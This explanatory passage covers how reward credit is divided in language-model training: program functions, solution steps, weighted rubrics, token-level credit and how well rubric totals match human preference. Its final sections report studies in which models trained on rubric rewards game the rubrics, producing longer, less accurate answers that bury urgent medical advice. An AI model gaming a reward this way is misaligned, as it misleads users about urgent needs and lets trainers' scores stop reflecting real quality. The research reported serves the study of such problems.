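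The most popular suggestions don't always make the best set. In one of their examples, a user asks for weekend trips near Seattle and the model suggests three national parks. Suppose 70 percent of users would enjoy any of the parks, and the rest would enjoy only a tour of the Boeing factory. The third park pleases nobody whom the first two don't, so replacing it with the less popular factory tour raises the share of users pleased from 70 to 100 percent.

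### Code that runs only when complete

Suppose a program needs five functions, and scores 10 if all five are right and 0 otherwise. Removing any one of them loses all 10 points, so the losses from the five separate removals add up to 50. If we instead add the functions in the order the model wrote them, the last one gets all 10 points and the others get nothing.

The advantage of each function is more informative here. Suppose the policy gets each function right 80 percent of the time and never goes back to correct one. At the start, the chance that all five will be right is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the expected score is 3.28. These are the credits for a program that works and for one whose third function is wrong:

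| Function | Credit in the working program | Credit in the failed program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| Second | +1.02 | +1.02 |
| Third | +1.28 | −5.12 |
| Fourth | +1.60 | 0 |
| Fifth | +2.00 | 0 |

The credits for the failed program correctly locate the mistake. But the fourth and fifth functions get no credit, although both are correct, because the program was already certain to fail. A programmer would want to keep them, since fixing the third function would raise the score from 0 to 10. The gain from this repair is well defined, even though the failed program has no points to divide.

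As with the false sentence about revenue, there may be more than one way to correct a program. If one function returns a distance in metres and the next expects feet, changing either function would fix the mismatch.

### A wrong final step

A later part can also ruin the parts before it. Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem is correct until the last step, which contains an addition error. A student who only wants the answer gives it 0. If the solution had stopped before that step, she could have finished it herself and would have given it 6. If the last step had been correct, she would have given it 10.

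The wrong step therefore lowered the score by 6 points compared with leaving it out, and by 10 compared with getting it right. Both figures are well defined. Dividing the final score among the steps is less helpful, because that score is 0. If the wrong step scores 0 alone, the Shapley values are +3 for the good steps together and −3 for the wrong one, but +6 and −6 also add up to 0.

Whether each step is correct doesn't depend on the score. A student who wanted to learn the method might find the solution useful despite the mistake, and a judge who knew this would score it higher.

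### Replacing one score with a list of criteria

Trainers can avoid dividing an overall score by scoring separate qualities first. A rubric for this purpose is a list of criteria with a weight for each. A judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the score is

score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, usually guided by a reference answer. They set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a likely mistake.

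One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria, whose weights add up to 5.3. A response that met every criterion except the one for the safe dose would still score 4.3, or 81 percent.

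The best version of rubric training in these experiments did up to 31 percent better on HealthBench, a medical test that uses physicians' rubrics, than training with a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10. On a multiple-choice science test, the improvement was up to 7 percent. But in that version the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, so there was no weighted sum to divide.

As in essay marking, whoever writes the rubric sets the weights. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, finance experts set the weights of 129 criteria. Using the right file extension counts for 0.08 percent of the score, and an accurate final calculation for 10.36 percent.

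Some weights are plainly bad. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), equal weights let a response that names the wrong capital of France beat one that says Paris, because the wrong response has a heading and a friendly closing. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats weights as claims that can be tested by comparing their order with an expert panel's views on which criteria are necessary. Such a test could show that accuracy deserves more weight than the file extension, but experts who agree on that could still reasonably disagree about whether accuracy deserves 10 percent or 15.

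### From criteria to tokens

Once the weights and the judge's verdicts are fixed, the score divides exactly among the criteria, as an MQM score does among the marked errors. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, use this to divide a response's lead over its group:

credit of a criterion = its share of the weight × (1 if met or 0 if not − the fraction of the group that met it)

Suppose a response about back pain recommends a painkiller (A) and gives the warning (B) but leaves out the good wishes (C). The trainer compares this response with a group of four responses, of which it is one. All four recommend a painkiller, two give the warning and three include good wishes.

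| Criterion | Share of the weight | Met? | Fraction of the group that met it | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends a suitable painkiller | 0.5 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Warns about other medicines | 0.4 | Yes | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Is kind | 0.1 | No | 0.75 | −0.075 |

The credits add up to 0.125, which is the response's score of 0.9 minus the group's average of 0.775. Anyone who accepts the rubric, the verdicts and the comparison group must get the same numbers.

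These credits are assigned to criteria, but training still requires a number for each token. One sentence may help meet two criteria, and the penalty for unkindness is for something the response left out, so no particular words caused it.

Zhu and colleagues spread each criterion's credit over the tokens much as MRTPO does, giving more to tokens where seeing the criterion changes the model's predictions most. They tried several measures of this change while keeping the rule for each criterion's total credit the same. These are the average scores on seven medical and scientific tests:

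| How the credit was spread over tokens | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 55.3% |
| Equally | 60.3% |
| By a symmetric measure of the change (the standard method) | 64.5% |
| By a one-sided measure, reverse KL divergence | 61.7% |
| By the opposite one-sided measure, forward KL divergence | 59.2% |
| By the change in the probability of the token written | 54.2% |
| By the standard weights in shuffled positions | 53.1% |

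As with MRTPO, shuffling the weights removed the benefit, and here it left the model worse than it started. But every method in the table is compatible with the same credits for the criteria. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) adds another option, a separate model that learns to score each token's relevance to a criterion.

### Whether the total matches overall preference

A rubric's total can be well defined and still measure helpfulness poorly. Researchers check for this by comparing totals with people's overall preferences.

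In *SpeechCritic* (2026), people compared pairs of speech samples on five qualities and overall. A formula that weighted the five qualities equally predicted the overall choices as well as a more flexible formula, which was right 92.1 percent of the time. On a second set, in English and Spanish, the equal-weight formula was right 82.6 percent of the time. The five qualities evidently cover most of what people cared about, although a halo effect may explain some of the match.

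More detailed lists of criteria don't always bring judgments closer to people's. In *BlenderWorld* (2026), a test of programs that build 3D scenes, language models judged the results with an itemized rubric and also scored a few broad dimensions. For every judge model, the broad scores agreed with people's preferences more often than the itemized ones. Averaging the two gave the highest agreement, up to 83 percent of 147 cases. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports a larger difference for judging whether responses followed instructions. GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by tau, was 0.536 with a single overall rubric and 0.167 with separate criteria.

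*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the two approaches with 51 lawyers. A language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks, with instructions to make each answer excellent, good or intermediate. When lawyers chose between two answers, they picked the one meant to be better 66.9 percent of the time. When they scored answers with rubrics written by legal experts, the one meant to be better got the higher total only 54.2 percent of the time, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 50 percent. Scoring an answer also took more than twice as long as choosing between two.

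Much of the lawyers' advantage over guessing may come from length, because the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge some pairs again after reversing which answer was longer, and they estimate that about two-thirds of the advantage was associated with length. Some of that association may be legitimate, since a good legal answer often has to discuss more exceptions.

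### What the list leaves out

Critics of rubrics say that a list misses things an overall judgment would catch. Training makes this worse, because the model learns to satisfy the list. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical rubrics and had three leading language models compare its responses with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

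On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 2.91 points lower on conciseness and 0.85 points lower on accuracy. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or waste the reader's time.

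One reply is that the criteria may be fine and the trouble may come from adding them up. Under a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can offset a missed emergency. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this by training models with the same criteria combined in different ways. It measures coverage, the score on rubrics like those used in training, and appropriateness, the score on physicians' criteria kept out of training, such as whether the response states an urgent referral clearly.

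| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score after reading the list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When told "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Changing the weights didn't help. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) similarly finds no consistent benefit from reweighting a fixed set of criteria when judging responses. Appropriateness fell 28 points in training, and grouping the criteria or scoring them together recovered 9 to 11 of those points, so the reply to the critics is partly right. The remaining loss fits the critics' view that something is missing from the list of criteria.

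Rubrics still have an advantage. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that we can work out which response scores higher on a rubric from the verdicts on its criteria, but we can't tell from a bare overall preference which criteria either response met. A trainer who finds that models bury urgent advice can add a criterion against it.

Grouping criteria loses some of this detail. Suppose three criteria earn 6 points together, but only if a response meets all of them. They then need each other like the steps of a recipe, so no criterion has a definite share of the 6 points. The rule in *V-Rubrics* (2026), which cancels the credit from other criteria when a response makes a specified mistake, creates the same difficulty as the wrong final step. The plain weighted sum is the easiest of these rules to divide, but a model trained with it learned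 to bury urgent advice.
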